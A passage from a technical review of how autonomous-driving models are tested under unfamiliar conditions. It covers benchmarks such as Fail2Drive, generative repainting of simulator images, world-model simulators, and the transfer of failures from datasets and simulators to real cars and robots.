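With the printed walls, all four models' scores fell from around 100 to zero. SimLingo sometimes planned a path along the road in the picture. TF++ also failed to react, although the picture does not change the distances that LiDAR measures. When a small group of pedestrians walked along the lane, SimLingo's combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it hit them in 87% of cases. Its written explanations often mentioned a car or cyclist that was not there.

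Construction sites gave the clearest evidence of memorised cues. TF++ fell from 33 to zero when the researchers removed the main warning sign. PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to zero when they removed the cones and left the sign. Both changes removed the cue that had triggered the lane change but left the site blocking the lane.

Models handled animals better when they looked somewhat like pedestrians. TF++ and HiP-AD were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles. Some apparent failures were less serious than they look. SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios when snow or stickers covered part of the sign. The car still stopped, but too far from the line, which CARLA penalises.

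A model can apparently learn to wait at a blocked road without training on that exact situation. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes a model that trains on the moments in its own driving just before an expert has to take over. It stopped at blocked roads where SimLingo often drove on, and its success rate on the shifted routes was about 11 points higher.

### Perceiving an obstacle without braking

In one blocked-road test, TF++ detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to drive on at full speed. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of failure in Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA. It takes camera images and the car's recent motion as input, writes out its reasoning, and plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

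The researchers used Fail2Drive to build pairs of CARLA scenes that were identical except that one had a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 8–30 m ahead. Alpamayo's planned path ran into the obstacle in 58.1% of samples at six "seen" sites and 65.0% at six "new" ones. These labels refer to small decoders that the researchers fitted to the model's internal data. They did not train Alpamayo on either set of sites, so the gap does not measure how well it handles new places.

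A linear decoder could distinguish scenes with an obstacle from empty ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.998 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet contact occurred in every scene with the obstacle 8–12 m away. Most plans at 8 m included braking, but it came too late to avoid contact.

Removing the car's recent motion from the input changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras. In another test, the researchers took a vehicle stopped 8 m ahead and turned it sideways. The share of written reasoning that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned path became 0.41 m longer.

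To test whether the model could produce a safe plan, Cercola and colleagues supplied the obstacle's exact position and size. As the model generated its path, they steered it away from going past a safe stopping point. They did not change the network. Contact fell to 14.5% at the seen sites and 6.0% at the new ones. All remaining contacts at the seen sites came at 8 m, where a car or truck left no room to stop, so about a quarter of the original contacts at those sites were probably unavoidable.

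These results are open-loop, and a model that replans as it approaches might still stop in time. The researchers tested this in a simulator that reconstructs real driving scenes. When they placed a stationary vehicle 40 m ahead in 24 scenes, the rate of front collisions rose from about one in four runs to about four in five. Of the 18 scenes the car had driven without a front collision, 13 now ended in one. Gentle braking of at most 1.4 m/s² would have been enough to stop.

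In a second closed-loop test, the researchers stopped a vehicle already in the recorded scene. The car had to brake to avoid this vehicle in 24 scenes, and it failed to do so in 13 of them. When the car was given the exact obstacle position and its plan was steered in the same way, it had no collisions.

### Blaming perception for a crash

A crash into an unfamiliar object does not prove that perception missed it. Cercola and colleagues distinguish three possible causes:

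- The model's internal data contains no information about the hazard.
- The model cannot produce a safe plan, even with that information.
- The information is there and the model can plan safely, but the information has too little influence on the plan.

Better detection would fix only the failures caused by perception errors. PlanT 2.0's results are the strongest evidence that there are other causes, because the model receives correct object positions and still lost a larger share of its success rate than any other model. Perception does fail in other cases. TF++ sometimes detected nothing when a large obstacle was clearly visible in its LiDAR data. It also misjudged the angle of badly parked cars, yet sometimes passed them safely.

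If a car has separate perception and planning software, engineers can rerun a simulated crash and give the planner the true list of objects. If the car still crashes, the planner fails even with correct information. If it doesn't, the perception error was necessary for the crash, but the planner may also be at fault. For example, the 12 cm position errors in Sadeghi and colleagues' left-turn test are small enough that a planner should arguably tolerate them.

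Models such as Alpamayo have no such list to replace, and a decoder is a weaker test because it can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. The decoder fitted to CARLA images also failed on images from the closed-loop simulator. After the researchers refitted it, it distinguished vehicles from empty road better than it distinguished stopped vehicles from moving ones. Alpamayo may therefore have detected a car ahead without detecting that it had stopped, in which case some of the closed-loop collisions were perception failures after all.

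### Hand-written scenes and all-or-nothing changes

Pairing isolates the effect of whatever differs between the two routes, so the meaning of a result depends on the ordinary route. When an animal replaces a pedestrian, the car's task stays the same and only the obstacle's appearance and shape change. In all four classes that require an unfamiliar behaviour, the shifted route also adds a task. The ordinary counterpart of a wall is an open road, so the drop to zero combines the effect of the picture with the effect of having to stop. A comparison route with a truck in the wall's place would separate the two effects.

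Fail2Drive's scenarios are all handwritten, and it has no automated search for new ones. Its 100 route pairs cover 17 classes, or about six pairs per class, so the results for any single class are uncertain. Gerstenecker and colleagues provide a drag-and-drop editor for adding scenes, whereas generative models can insert objects that nobody has built for the simulator.

A fixed public benchmark also becomes more familiar as developers use it. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a layer of driving skills, such as planning a path around an obstacle, to existing models. This raised the success rate of one model, AutoMoT, from 64% to 82% over all 200 routes, and then to 89% after the researchers revised the skills using Fail2Drive itself.

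The shifted routes also do not identify the smallest change that causes a failure, because an obstacle is either present or absent. *Beyond Infraction Scores* extends Fail2Drive's software to measure how far an obstacle must stick out into the lane to cause a failure. In one test, a vending machine stuck out by 0.49–0.68 m, always leaving enough room to pass. HiP-AD's chance of passing without contact fell below one half at about 0.60 m. The rule-based expert hit the machine in all 36 runs, so an expert's failure does not prove that a scene is impossible.

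The same study also placed 14 different objects half a metre into the lane, leaving about 8 m free. All six driving systems passed 12 of the objects without contact in every run, but some stopped or hesitated at the vending machine or a plastic chair. The kind of object can therefore matter even when its distance into the lane stays the same.

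## Producing test scenes with generative models

Generative models, which learn from large collections of images to produce new ones, can add scenes that nobody has built for a simulator and make simulated images look more realistic. The Udacity simulator, for example, offers day, night, rain, snow and fog, but no deserts or dust storms. Engineers can describe a dust storm in a text prompt, or use a generative model to redraw a simulated street in the style of a photograph. But generative models make mistakes, so if a car crashes after its camera image shows a badly drawn road, the driving model may not be at fault.

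### Repainting the simulator's images

*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) places a generator between the Udacity simulator and the driving model. The generator changes the appearance of each camera frame before it reaches the driving model, while the simulator still calculates how the car moves and whether it crashes. Some earlier systems, such as DriveGAN, learned the physics from recordings as well. Baresi and colleagues argue that such systems can't simulate crashes reliably because their training data contains none.

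The researchers compared three ways of repainting a frame with diffusion models:

- **Instruction editing** follows a command such as "change season to autumn" and may alter any part of the image.
- **Inpainting** keeps the pixels that show the road, which the simulator identifies exactly, and generates everything else from a text description.
- **Inpainting with refinement** adds noise to the inpainted image and removes it again, so that the road blends in with its new surroundings. A map of the edges in the original frame helps to preserve the road's shape.

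They began with 52 conditions, including smoke, and left out snow because it would change the car's grip as well as the view. To measure how unfamiliar each condition was, they trained a network to reconstruct the driving models' training images, then recorded its error on the repainted images. They chose nine conditions, which did not include smoke: three familiar (sunny, summer and afternoon), three intermediate (autumn, desert and winter) and three unfamiliar (dust storm, forest and night).

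### Rejecting bad images and saving time

If a generator changes the road's shape when it repaints a simulator image, the test is unfair, because the correct steering for the image is then wrong for the simulated road. Baresi and colleagues therefore used a segmentation network to mark the road in the original and repainted images. They scored the similarity of the two road areas from 0 to 1, and discarded and regenerated any image that scored below 0.9.

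Baresi and colleagues tested this filter by asking people whether the road was the same in 108 pairs of images, half of which the filter had accepted. For 87 pairs, at least two-thirds of the participants gave the same answer. The filter had accepted 51 of these, and participants judged that the road had changed in three of them. It had rejected the other 36, of which participants considered 16 valid. They report the three errors as 3% of all the pairs, but the error rate among accepted images, about 6%, is more relevant because only those images reach the driving model.

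The diffusion models took between 0.9 and 2.2 seconds per frame, and consecutive frames could look very different. The researchers solved both problems by training smaller networks, called CycleGANs, to imitate the diffusion models' output, with one network for each of the 27 combinations of condition and method. A CycleGAN takes about 12 milliseconds per frame. A test run took 15.7 minutes without repainting, 16 minutes with the CycleGANs, and 53 to 77 minutes with the diffusion models. However, the people in the study judged images from the diffusion models, not the CycleGANs.

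### Six hundred failures

The researchers tested four lane-keeping models, including DAVE-2, in 108 runs. They counted a failure whenever the car left its lane or hit something. Each failure count in the table, except the totals, covers 12 runs.

| Method | Images rejected | Failures, familiar conditions | Failures, intermediate | Failures, unfamiliar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 48% | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
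| Inpainting | Under 1% | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 12% | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

The simulator's own conditions produced 31 failures, so Baresi and colleagues describe their method as finding 20 times more. They don't state how many runs used the simulator's conditions, so the ratio is hard to interpret. If there were 16 runs, for example, the repainted runs had only about three times as many failures per run.

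Instruction editing caused more than two-thirds of the failures, but people rated its images the least realistic. The unfamiliar conditions it generated were much further from the training data, with a reconstruction error of 0.218, compared with about 0.08 for the other two methods. The high failure count could therefore come from harder scenes or worse images, and the experiment can't separate the two.

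When the researchers added the repainted images to the training data, failures under the simulator's own conditions fell by an average of 35%, and by up to 82% in fog. Some of this improvement may have come from the extra training alone.

In CARLA tests, InterFuser, a driving model that uses three cameras and LiDAR, committed no violations with the original images but ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles with repainted ones. For these tests, the filter also checked pedestrians, vehicles, signs and traffic lights. But it compares the areas that these objects cover, so it could accept a traffic light that had changed from red to green. Checking the colour of the lights in those 25 cases would show whether the driving model was at fault.

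### DESIGNATE: search first, then redraw

Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, used a generator to make simulated scenes look real, rather than to add new conditions. Their tool, DESIGNATE, combines it with a search in four steps:

1. Choose a position and direction for the car in the AirSim simulator.
2. Take the simulator's map of the scene, which gives the correct class of every pixel.
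3. Turn the map into a realistic street image with Pix2PixHD, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN learns by trying to fool a second network that distinguishes real images from generated ones.
4. Run the perception model on the image and compare its output with the map.

An evolutionary algorithm repeats these steps, looking for images that the model labels badly and that differ from those already found. The tests are open-loop. The researchers applied DESIGNATE to DeepLabV3, a segmentation network trained on the same Cityscapes street photographs as the generator. They measured accuracy by intersection over union (IoU) for cars.

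One of the comparison methods, TACTIC, uses a GAN to change the weather in real photographs and searches for versions that the model labels badly. In the table, a lower IoU means the method found worse errors, and a higher diversity score means its images differed more from each other.

| Method | Average IoU for cars | IoU at the lowest quartile | Average diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DESIGNATE | 0.54 | 0.00 | 15.3 |
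| DESIGNATE without the GAN | 0.78 | 0.68 | 12.1 |
| Random scenes with the GAN | 0.69 | 0.58 | 10.8 |
| TACTIC | 0.81 | 0.75 | 10.1 |

DESIGNATE found worse errors than random search did, and its images were more varied. The model averaged 0.69 on the random scenes, close to its 0.71 on real Cityscapes photographs, so the GAN apparently doesn't make ordinary scenes much harder to label.

The comparison with TACTIC is less reliable. The model's median IoU was 0.10 on TACTIC's rain and daytime snow images, but Attaoui and colleagues found that these images showed no visible cars. TACTIC's published average apparently excludes most of them. Including them would lower the average over its five weather conditions to about 0.52, slightly below DESIGNATE's. A tool can therefore seem better at finding errors because its generator erases the objects the model is supposed to detect.

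DESIGNATE needs a simulator that provides the correct answer for every pixel, which many simulators do not. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (Attaoui and Pastore, 2025) introduces ORBIT, a follow-up tool that removes this requirement and was tested on images of Mars. ORBIT looks for signs that the model may be wrong, such as uncertain predictions or outputs that change when the image gets noisier. The most effective check was to flip the image and compare the model's outputs. If the model labels a rock on the left, it should label the same rock on the right of the mirror image. This check worked about as well as having the correct answers, but it can't reveal an object that the model misses in both versions.

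### World models and OmniDreams

The generators in these tools redraw scenes that a conventional simulator has already laid out in detail. A driving world model needs much less detail, because it generates the camera view as the car moves. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (June 2026) presents one that NVIDIA made by further training its general video model, Cosmos, on about 21,500 hours of driving in 15 countries. Waymo has also introduced a world model, which generates LiDAR data as well as camera images.

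OmniDreams works with AlpaSim, NVIDIA's closed-loop driving simulator. The first camera frame usually comes from a recording, and the two programs then repeat this cycle:

1. The driving model plans a path.
2. AlpaSim sends OmniDreams the planned path, along with the positions of other road users.
3. OmniDreams draws the lanes and road users as simple lines and boxes, as seen from each camera.
4. It generates realistic frames from this drawing, a text description of the conditions, and its own recent frames.
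5. The driving model receives the new frames and plans again.

The four-camera version generates 16 frames at a time, and the car has to keep to its planned path for all of them. The frames cover 533 milliseconds of driving. In that time the hypothetical car from the first section, travelling at 12 m/s, would use 6.4 m of its 8 m safety margin. The simulator could therefore be the cause of a late reaction in a test.

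NVIDIA compared OmniDreams with NuRec, its simulator that reconstructs 3D scenes from recordings. Four driving models drove through the same 501 scenes in both, for 20 seconds per scene. The models ranked in the same order in both by total collisions and departures from the road. NVIDIA calls this direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful substitute for the real world.

That claim is too strong. Three of the four models were Alpamayo 1.5 with four, two and one cameras, and the fourth was a version of OmniDreams that NVIDIA had turned into a driving model. A simulator could rank these models correctly and still cause many false failures. NVIDIA also counted incidents only when the car was within 4 m of its recorded path. It developed both simulators and all the driving models and reported the results itself, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

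OmniDreams has a clearer advantage over NuRec when the car leaves the recorded path. NuRec's video quality dropped sharply there because it had to show views that no camera had recorded, while OmniDreams' quality stayed much more stable. NVIDIA measured quality by Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real videos. A low FVD means that the generated videos resemble ordinary driving footage, but a particular object in them may still look wrong.

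The quality of OmniDreams' videos also declines over time. In one test, their FVD rose from 96 in the first five seconds to 268 in the last five seconds of a 20-second run. A failure near the end of a run is therefore weaker evidence than one near the start. OmniDreams also needs several of NVIDIA's GB300 processors to generate four camera views in real time.

Engineers can insert an unfamiliar object, such as an unusual animal, into the first frame, but the standard version of the model tends to distort it because the drawing of the scene contains no matching box. NVIDIA trained another version with some of the boxes for moving objects removed at random, so that it learned to keep such objects in view without them. NVIDIA provides only example images for unfamiliar objects, in which the inserted objects move plausibly.

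NVIDIA doesn't report how often this works or whether any driving model avoided the objects. AlpaSim presumably can't register a collision with an animal that has no box in the simulator, as with a fallen tree that exists only in the camera image.

### One hazard in a real photograph

Generators can also add a single hazard to a real camera image. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to edit 66 driving scenes from Germany, adding hazards such as a fire on the road, an oncoming vehicle in the car's lane, or a falling cyclist. Each hazard had to follow plausibly from the previous two seconds.

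The researchers tested four driving models that explain their reasoning before planning a path. They used Gemini to judge whether the explanation and the path each responded to the hazard, and whether the two were consistent. Alpamayo 1.5 planned a path that responded to the hazard in 15% of scenes. The researchers' own model, trained to give explanations that match its actions, did so in 32%. The strictest measure required the explanation and the path to both respond to the hazard and to be consistent with each other. Their model met it in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo in 4.6%, or about five scenes and three, so the reported 1.6-fold improvement depends on two scenes.

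The test is open-loop, and it doesn't find minimal perturbations. Adding one hazard to an otherwise unchanged scene is a small change in meaning, but the researchers designed every hazard to demand a clear change of plan. They didn't look for the smallest fire or the most distant cyclist that the models would mishandle.

None of the four models had been trained on AI-generated images, and Foutter and colleagues caution that the scores are a rough indication of robustness, not a measure of driving ability. Adding harmless objects with the same generator would help show how much the editing itself affects the models. People would also need to check the judgements, because Gemini both created the hazards and graded the responses.

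### When the generator is at fault

All of these methods depend on a generator trained mostly on ordinary scenes, which is most likely to make mistakes with rare content. For example, when Attaoui and colleagues added their GAN to DeepJanus, the boundary search tool, distant cars disappeared from the images because the GAN's training photographs had no labelled cars that small. A distant car can matter at motorway speeds, although the researchers consider such cars irrelevant to driving.

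Generator errors can also make a test too easy. If a generator draws an overturned lorry as an upright one, the perception model may pass the test even though it would fail to recognise a real overturned lorry. Engineers are less likely to notice this kind of error because they have little reason to inspect a test that the model passed.

DESIGNATE also checks for the opposite case, in which the generated image makes the model look worse than it is. It runs the model on both the simulator's original image and the GAN's version, and discards the scene if the IoU is more than 0.1 lower on the GAN's version. The tool treats a drop from 0.80 to zero, for example, as a sign that the GAN has erased or distorted a car. This check removes many bad images, but also any good ones in which realistic shadows or reflections make the model fail. If the model scores only 0.05 on the original, the tool keeps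 the scene even if the GAN has erased the car, because the score cannot drop by more than 0.1.

Another check is to run a separate perception model on the generated images. Baresi and colleagues did this with their segmentation filter, and NVIDIA ran an object detector and a lane detector on OmniDreams' videos. Such checks work for roads and ordinary cars but are weak for unfamiliar objects. If a detector has no class for a mattress on the road, a missed detection doesn't show whether the generator rendered the mattress badly.

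For unfamiliar objects, human inspection is the most reliable check available. It is practical if people inspect only the failures and a random sample of the passes. Inspecting six hundred failures at ten seconds each would take 100 minutes. Video takes longer to inspect because an object may look right in one frame and change shape in the next.

A search for the smallest dangerous change would make it harder to tell why the car failed. Instruction editing has a setting that controls how strongly the generator follows the text, and engineers could raise it until the car fails. But Baresi and colleagues found that high values also distort the road, so the car might fail because of the distortion rather than the new conditions. Like the levels in KITTI-C, the setting isn't tied to a physical quantity such as visibility.

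## Whether failures carry over from datasets to simulators to roads

An error on a recorded or generated image matters only if it can lead to a hazard on the road. Showing that it can requires two inferences, one from errors on fixed data to the behaviour of a moving car, and one from a simulated car to a real one. Either inference can lead testers to miss real hazards or report false ones.

### From recorded data to a moving car

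Haq and others examined the step from datasets to simulators in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021). They took open-source networks that steer a car from camera images, measured their steering errors on fixed images (open-loop testing), and then let them drive in a physics-based simulator (closed-loop testing). Every large error in the open-loop tests led to a severe safety violation in the closed-loop tests, but many violations occurred without a large open-loop error. The researchers also looked for conditions that reliably predict when the two kinds of test agree, and found none.

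For these networks, a large open-loop error was a strong warning of unsafe driving, but small errors were poor evidence of safety. The 2019 study also found similar prediction errors on simulated and real images, so artificial graphics alone are unlikely to explain the disagreement. The result for large errors may not hold for object detectors, because a steering network's output moves the car directly, whereas failing to detect a pedestrian on the far pavement may not change how the car drives.

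*Mind the Gap!* (2021), by Stocco and others, gives a reason for the disagreement. Engineers usually score steering networks by mean squared error, the average squared difference from the correct angle. Nobody can predict how a series of small errors will lead to a failure, and the average discards their order.

An invented example shows why the order matters. Two steering networks are wrong by exactly half a degree in every frame, so both have a mean squared error of 0.25 square degrees. One always errs to the left, and the other alternates between left and right. If nothing corrects it, a constant steering error moves the car sideways by about

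y = δs² / 2L

Here δ is the error in radians, s is the distance travelled, and L is the distance between the axles. With L = 2.8 m and a speed of 12 m/s, the first network moves the car 0.9 m sideways in two seconds. That takes a 1.8 m wide car over the edge of a 3.5 m lane. At ten frames per second, the second network moves it less than 5 cm.

Feedback can also cancel an error. Suppose the first network steers back by one degree for every metre the car is off-centre. This correction balances the half-degree error when the car is half a metre off-centre, so the car can stay in its lane. An open-loop test cannot show this correction. But feedback can also increase the error if the training images include few off-centre views, because the further the car drifts, the more its camera images differ from the training images, and the next error may be larger.

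### Seventy-two perturbations on a full-size car

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* compared recorded data with driving on a public street. The street was 450 m long, with three curves, parked cars and no lane markings. The car, a Volkswagen Passat with five cameras and three LiDARs, drove at 20 km/h. The tests covered a version of DAVE-2 that steered using a camera, and Autoware Mini, which groups LiDAR points into objects and plans a path around them.

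The camera effects came from PerturbationDrive, and most of the LiDAR effects from 3D-Corruptions-AD and *MultiCorrupt*. The tests had three stages:

1. Alter a two-minute recording of the street and measure how much each system's output changes.
2. Time each effect on the car's own computer. Reject camera effects that take more than 33 milliseconds per frame and LiDAR effects that take more than 200 milliseconds per scan.
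3. Alter the live sensor data as the car drives, starting at the highest intensity and lowering it until the car passes.

The second stage removed some of the most relevant effects because they were too slow. The camera fog filter took 288 milliseconds per frame, and *MultiCorrupt*'s snow took more than 35 seconds per scan. The researchers therefore wrote faster approximations of snow, rain and fog for the LiDAR.

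The table gives some of the results. For the camera, the third column shows the mean squared steering error relative to the output on unaltered images. For LiDAR, it shows the share of original detections the system kept. Camera effects had five levels and LiDAR effects three.

| Effect | Sensor | Change on recorded data | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving snowflakes | Camera | 2.66 | Failed at levels 2–5 |
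| Raindrops | Camera | 0.80 | Passed at the highest level |
| Smoke | Camera | 0.40 | Failed only at level 5 |
| JPEG compression | Camera | 0.35 | Failed at levels 3–5 |
| High-pass filter | Camera | 0.10 | Collided at level 5, near the end of the route |
| Random removal of points | LiDAR | 74% kept | Passed at the highest level |
| Impulse noise | LiDAR | 96% kept | Failed at all three levels |

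For the camera system, steering error on recorded data partly predicted failure rate, with a rank correlation of 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For LiDAR, the correlation between lost detections and failure rate was 0.40.

The researchers also report that the five worst camera cases on recorded data and the five worst on the road did not overlap. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because the car apparently drove only once with each effect at each level. Dozens of cases therefore tie for worst with a failure rate of 100%, and any choice of five among them is arbitrary. With single runs, some of the failures could also be due to chance.

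The LiDAR failures resemble those that Sadeghi and colleagues produced by adding small errors to a planner's input. Parked cars briefly disappeared from the list of detected objects and then reappeared, which may have kept the planner from settling on a path. Such gaps would barely lower the average share of detections kept. The inputs are not strictly OOD, however, because Autoware Mini finds objects by a fixed clustering rule and has no training data for them to differ from.

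In the study, researchers trained DAVE-2 further on altered copies of its original images, then drove the original and retrained versions with mud or raindrops on the windshield, in sun glare and on a wet road. The original version completed one of 12 runs and the retrained version completed all 12. This links the artificial effects to real ones, but the study has no simulator stage, so it does not measure how well a simulator predicts the car's failures.

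That is better evidence for training on altered images than the earlier PerturbationDrive experiment, in which the models also saw new scenes. Some of the gain may still come from the extra training itself. The researchers trained and tested the model on the same street, so the improvement may not carry over to another.

### Where a simulator can differ from the road

The second step, from simulator to road, depends on the reality gap, which is the difference between what a simulator shows and what happens in the real world. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of this gap and divides a test into six components, each of which may be real or simulated. The last column of the table adds invented examples from a test in which a car approaches a smoky fire scene.

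| Component | What it covers | How a simulated fire scene might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Road and weather | The smoke is equally thick everywhere |
| Actors | Other road users | Firefighters stand still instead of waving traffic away |
| Perception | Sensors and their data | The simulated lens never collects soot |
| Localization | The car's estimate of its position | The simulator supplies the exact position |
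| Actuation | Steering, brakes and vehicle dynamics | The tyres grip well on a road wet from the hoses |
| Computing and control | The computer and driving software | The detector runs faster than it would in the car |

A gap in any component can make the simulator miss failures the real car would have ("false confidence" in the review's terms) or produce failures that don't occur in reality ("false alarms"). False confidence is more dangerous, but false alarms waste engineers' time and may lead them to ignore real failures.

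A simulator that produces realistic images can still have errors in its other components. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan et al., 2026) gives calculated stopping distances of about 26 m on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet asphalt for a car travelling at 30 mph with a reaction time of one second. A simulator that adds rain to the camera image but keeps the grip of a dry road would let the car stop in about half the distance it needs.

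Engineers can narrow the gap between simulation and the road by making the simulator more realistic, with physics-based sensor models, measured vehicle dynamics, or scenes rebuilt from driving logs and crash reports. They can also train a model on widely varied simulated scenes so that it depends less on the look of any one simulator, or replace parts of the simulation with real hardware, for example by driving a real car among virtual traffic.

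In the review, 76% of studies try to reduce the gap, and 94% report some kind of measurement or validation. But only 61 of the 235 combine measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. Even a study with several measures may not show that a particular difference changes a test result. Validation can also be loose. For example, Vassilev and colleagues tested stop-sign detection mainly in CARLA and describe their findings as "qualitatively validated" with data from a test vehicle.

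### Rebuilding a street: Cam2Sim

One remedy is to copy a real street into the simulator. *Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this from camera images and a record of where the camera was. The tool takes the road layout from OpenStreetMap, detects the parked cars and places both in CARLA. It then fits a Gaussian splatting model to the images, representing the scene as many soft, coloured blobs in three dimensions that a computer can render from new viewpoints. As the simulated car moves, the driving model receives these rendered views instead of CARLA's own graphics.

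The researchers tested the tool with DAVE-2 on a Munich street that matches the description of the street in the 72-perturbation study. They made three runs in each setting.

| | Real car | Cam2Sim | CARLA graphics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Share of the route completed | 100% | 100% | 20–23% |
| Time outside the driving corridor | 0% | 67.3% of samples | Not reported |

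The failures with CARLA's graphics were false alarms. The simulator's graphics are an OOD input to a model trained on real photographs, so testing artificial fog in plain CARLA would have measured the combined effect of fog and unfamiliar graphics. Cam2Sim removed these false alarms but did not reproduce the real car's path. When the simulated car was outside the corridor, it was 0.49 m outside on average, which could determine whether it hits a parked car.

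The real car never failed in this experiment, so a simulator in which every car passes would have matched its results equally well. To show that Cam2Sim also avoids passing cars that would fail on the road, the experiment would need conditions that make the real car fail, such as the mud and glare from the other study. The tool also rebuilds only parked vehicles, not moving traffic.

### Simulated failures on a small robot

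*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) reports failures of a physical robot, a small wheeled LeoRover. A neural network steered it around a track marked with coloured tape. The perturbations were up to ten small circles of random noise, covering less than 10% of the camera image.

The researchers searched for circles that would change the network's steering as much as possible while altering as few pixels as possible. To find promising places for the circles, they estimated which pixels most influenced steering. They also scored each pattern on 51 varied images so that it would work on more than one view. In the simulator, a median of 70% of the resulting patterns drove the robot off the track, compared with 54% for a search without this guidance.

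The researchers then chose 60 patterns for the real robot, 30 that had caused a simulated failure and 30 that had not. They ran each pattern once on the robot and compared the result with two simulated runs, which gave 120 comparisons.

| | Robot failed | Robot passed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated run failed | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated run passed | 28 | 31 |

When a simulated run failed, the robot also failed in 58 of 61 comparisons, a precision of 95%. Predicting failure every time would already have achieved 72%, because the robot failed with 43 of the 60 patterns.

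Simulated passes were much less reliable. The robot failed in 28 of the 59 comparisons in which the simulated run passed, so the simulator caught 58 of the robot's 86 failures, a recall of 67%. Recall depends partly on how the researchers chose the patterns. If 70% of the simulated runs had failed, as in the full search, the same error rates would give a recall of about 82%.

Some of the 28 missed failures have causes other than unrealistic simulation. The simulated track was a large oval, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns, which left the robot less room to recover. The two tests also defined leaving the track differently. Testing on a simulated copy of the real track would show how many of these failures the simulator still misses.

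The result may not apply to cars, because the rover was a small robot with no traffic, pedestrians or high speeds to deal with, and one network steered it from one camera. Sohail and colleagues also added the same digital noise to the real and simulated images, so their result shows that the effect of a given alteration often carries over, but not that simulated smoke or dirt resembles the real thing.

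### The same output for different reasons

Even when a simulator and the real world give the same result, the model may rely on different evidence in each. A steering network might follow the edge of the road in a photograph and a pattern in the sky in an artificial version of it, yet choose the same angle. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, developed a test for this. "Mechanism parity" means that the model relies on similar evidence in both images. The test has four steps:

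1. Pair a real photograph with an artificial image of the same scene from the same viewpoint.
2. For each image, search for a small change that shifts the model's output by a set amount.
3. Map where that change altered the pixels. These are the areas that most affect the output.
4. Divide both maps into a 16 × 16 grid and compare them.

The difference between the maps is

D = (1/256) × Σ (M_real − M_artificial)², summed over the 256 squares

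where M is the average amount of change in a square. A low D means that the model relied on similar parts of the two images.

The researchers used 96 photographs from KITTI and artificial versions of them from ten image generators. They tested one model that steers, one that marks the drivable area and one that marks lane lines. In 426 of the 2,880 comparisons (14.8%), the artificial image scored well on appearance and output but poorly on the evidence behind the output. This count is weak evidence on its own, because the scoring rule would produce about 13.5% even if the evidence scores were unrelated to the appearance and output scores.

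Output agreement was a poor guide to whether the models had used the same evidence. If it were a good guide, D, the difference in evidence, would fall sharply as outputs became more alike, but the rank correlations were only −0.14 for drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines. For steering, the correlation was +0.22, so closer outputs went with slightly larger differences in evidence.

To check that the method can detect a known difference, Safaei and colleagues trained a copy of the steering model to read the angle from a small patch in the corner of the image. A second copy was trained with the same patches but had to get the angle from the road. They set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original model. The first copy's map concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the level expected by chance, and its D relative to the original model was about twice the second copy's.

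This check worked only for steering. A second way of mapping the evidence gave values of D very different from the first for steering and lane lines, although the two agreed well for drivable area. Safaei and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to find suspicious cases, not as proof of safety. Training some of the generators to reduce D brought no significant improvement.

The idea suggests a stricter standard, which the study did not test. A simulated failure would count only if the model failed on real data for the same reason. Suppose a car leaves its lane in artificial fog. If the fog hid the edge of the road, real fog might cause the same failure. But if the model reacted to the filter brightening the sky, the failure is weak evidence about real fog. It can still reveal a weakness in the model, but engineers should not use it to set a limit on fog density.

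### Tests that give different results each time

The rover's simulator did not always give the same result twice. Two runs of each pattern produced 61 failures in total, an odd number, so at least one pattern failed once and passed once. Software engineers call such tests flaky. In theory, a simulator repeats a run exactly if its random numbers start from the same seed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs running in parallel as possible reasons this fails in practice.

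Measured rates of flaky tests vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of test cases were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. Osikowicz and others found that about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). These figures measure the share of tests whose results can vary, not the chance that a single run gives the wrong result.

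Flakiness is particularly harmful to a search for the smallest change that causes a failure. Suppose a car is safe at the first four levels of a perturbation, but each run has a 5% chance of a spurious failure. A search that raises the level until the first failure will stop too early with probability 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Across 50 perturbations, it would report about nine thresholds that are too low.

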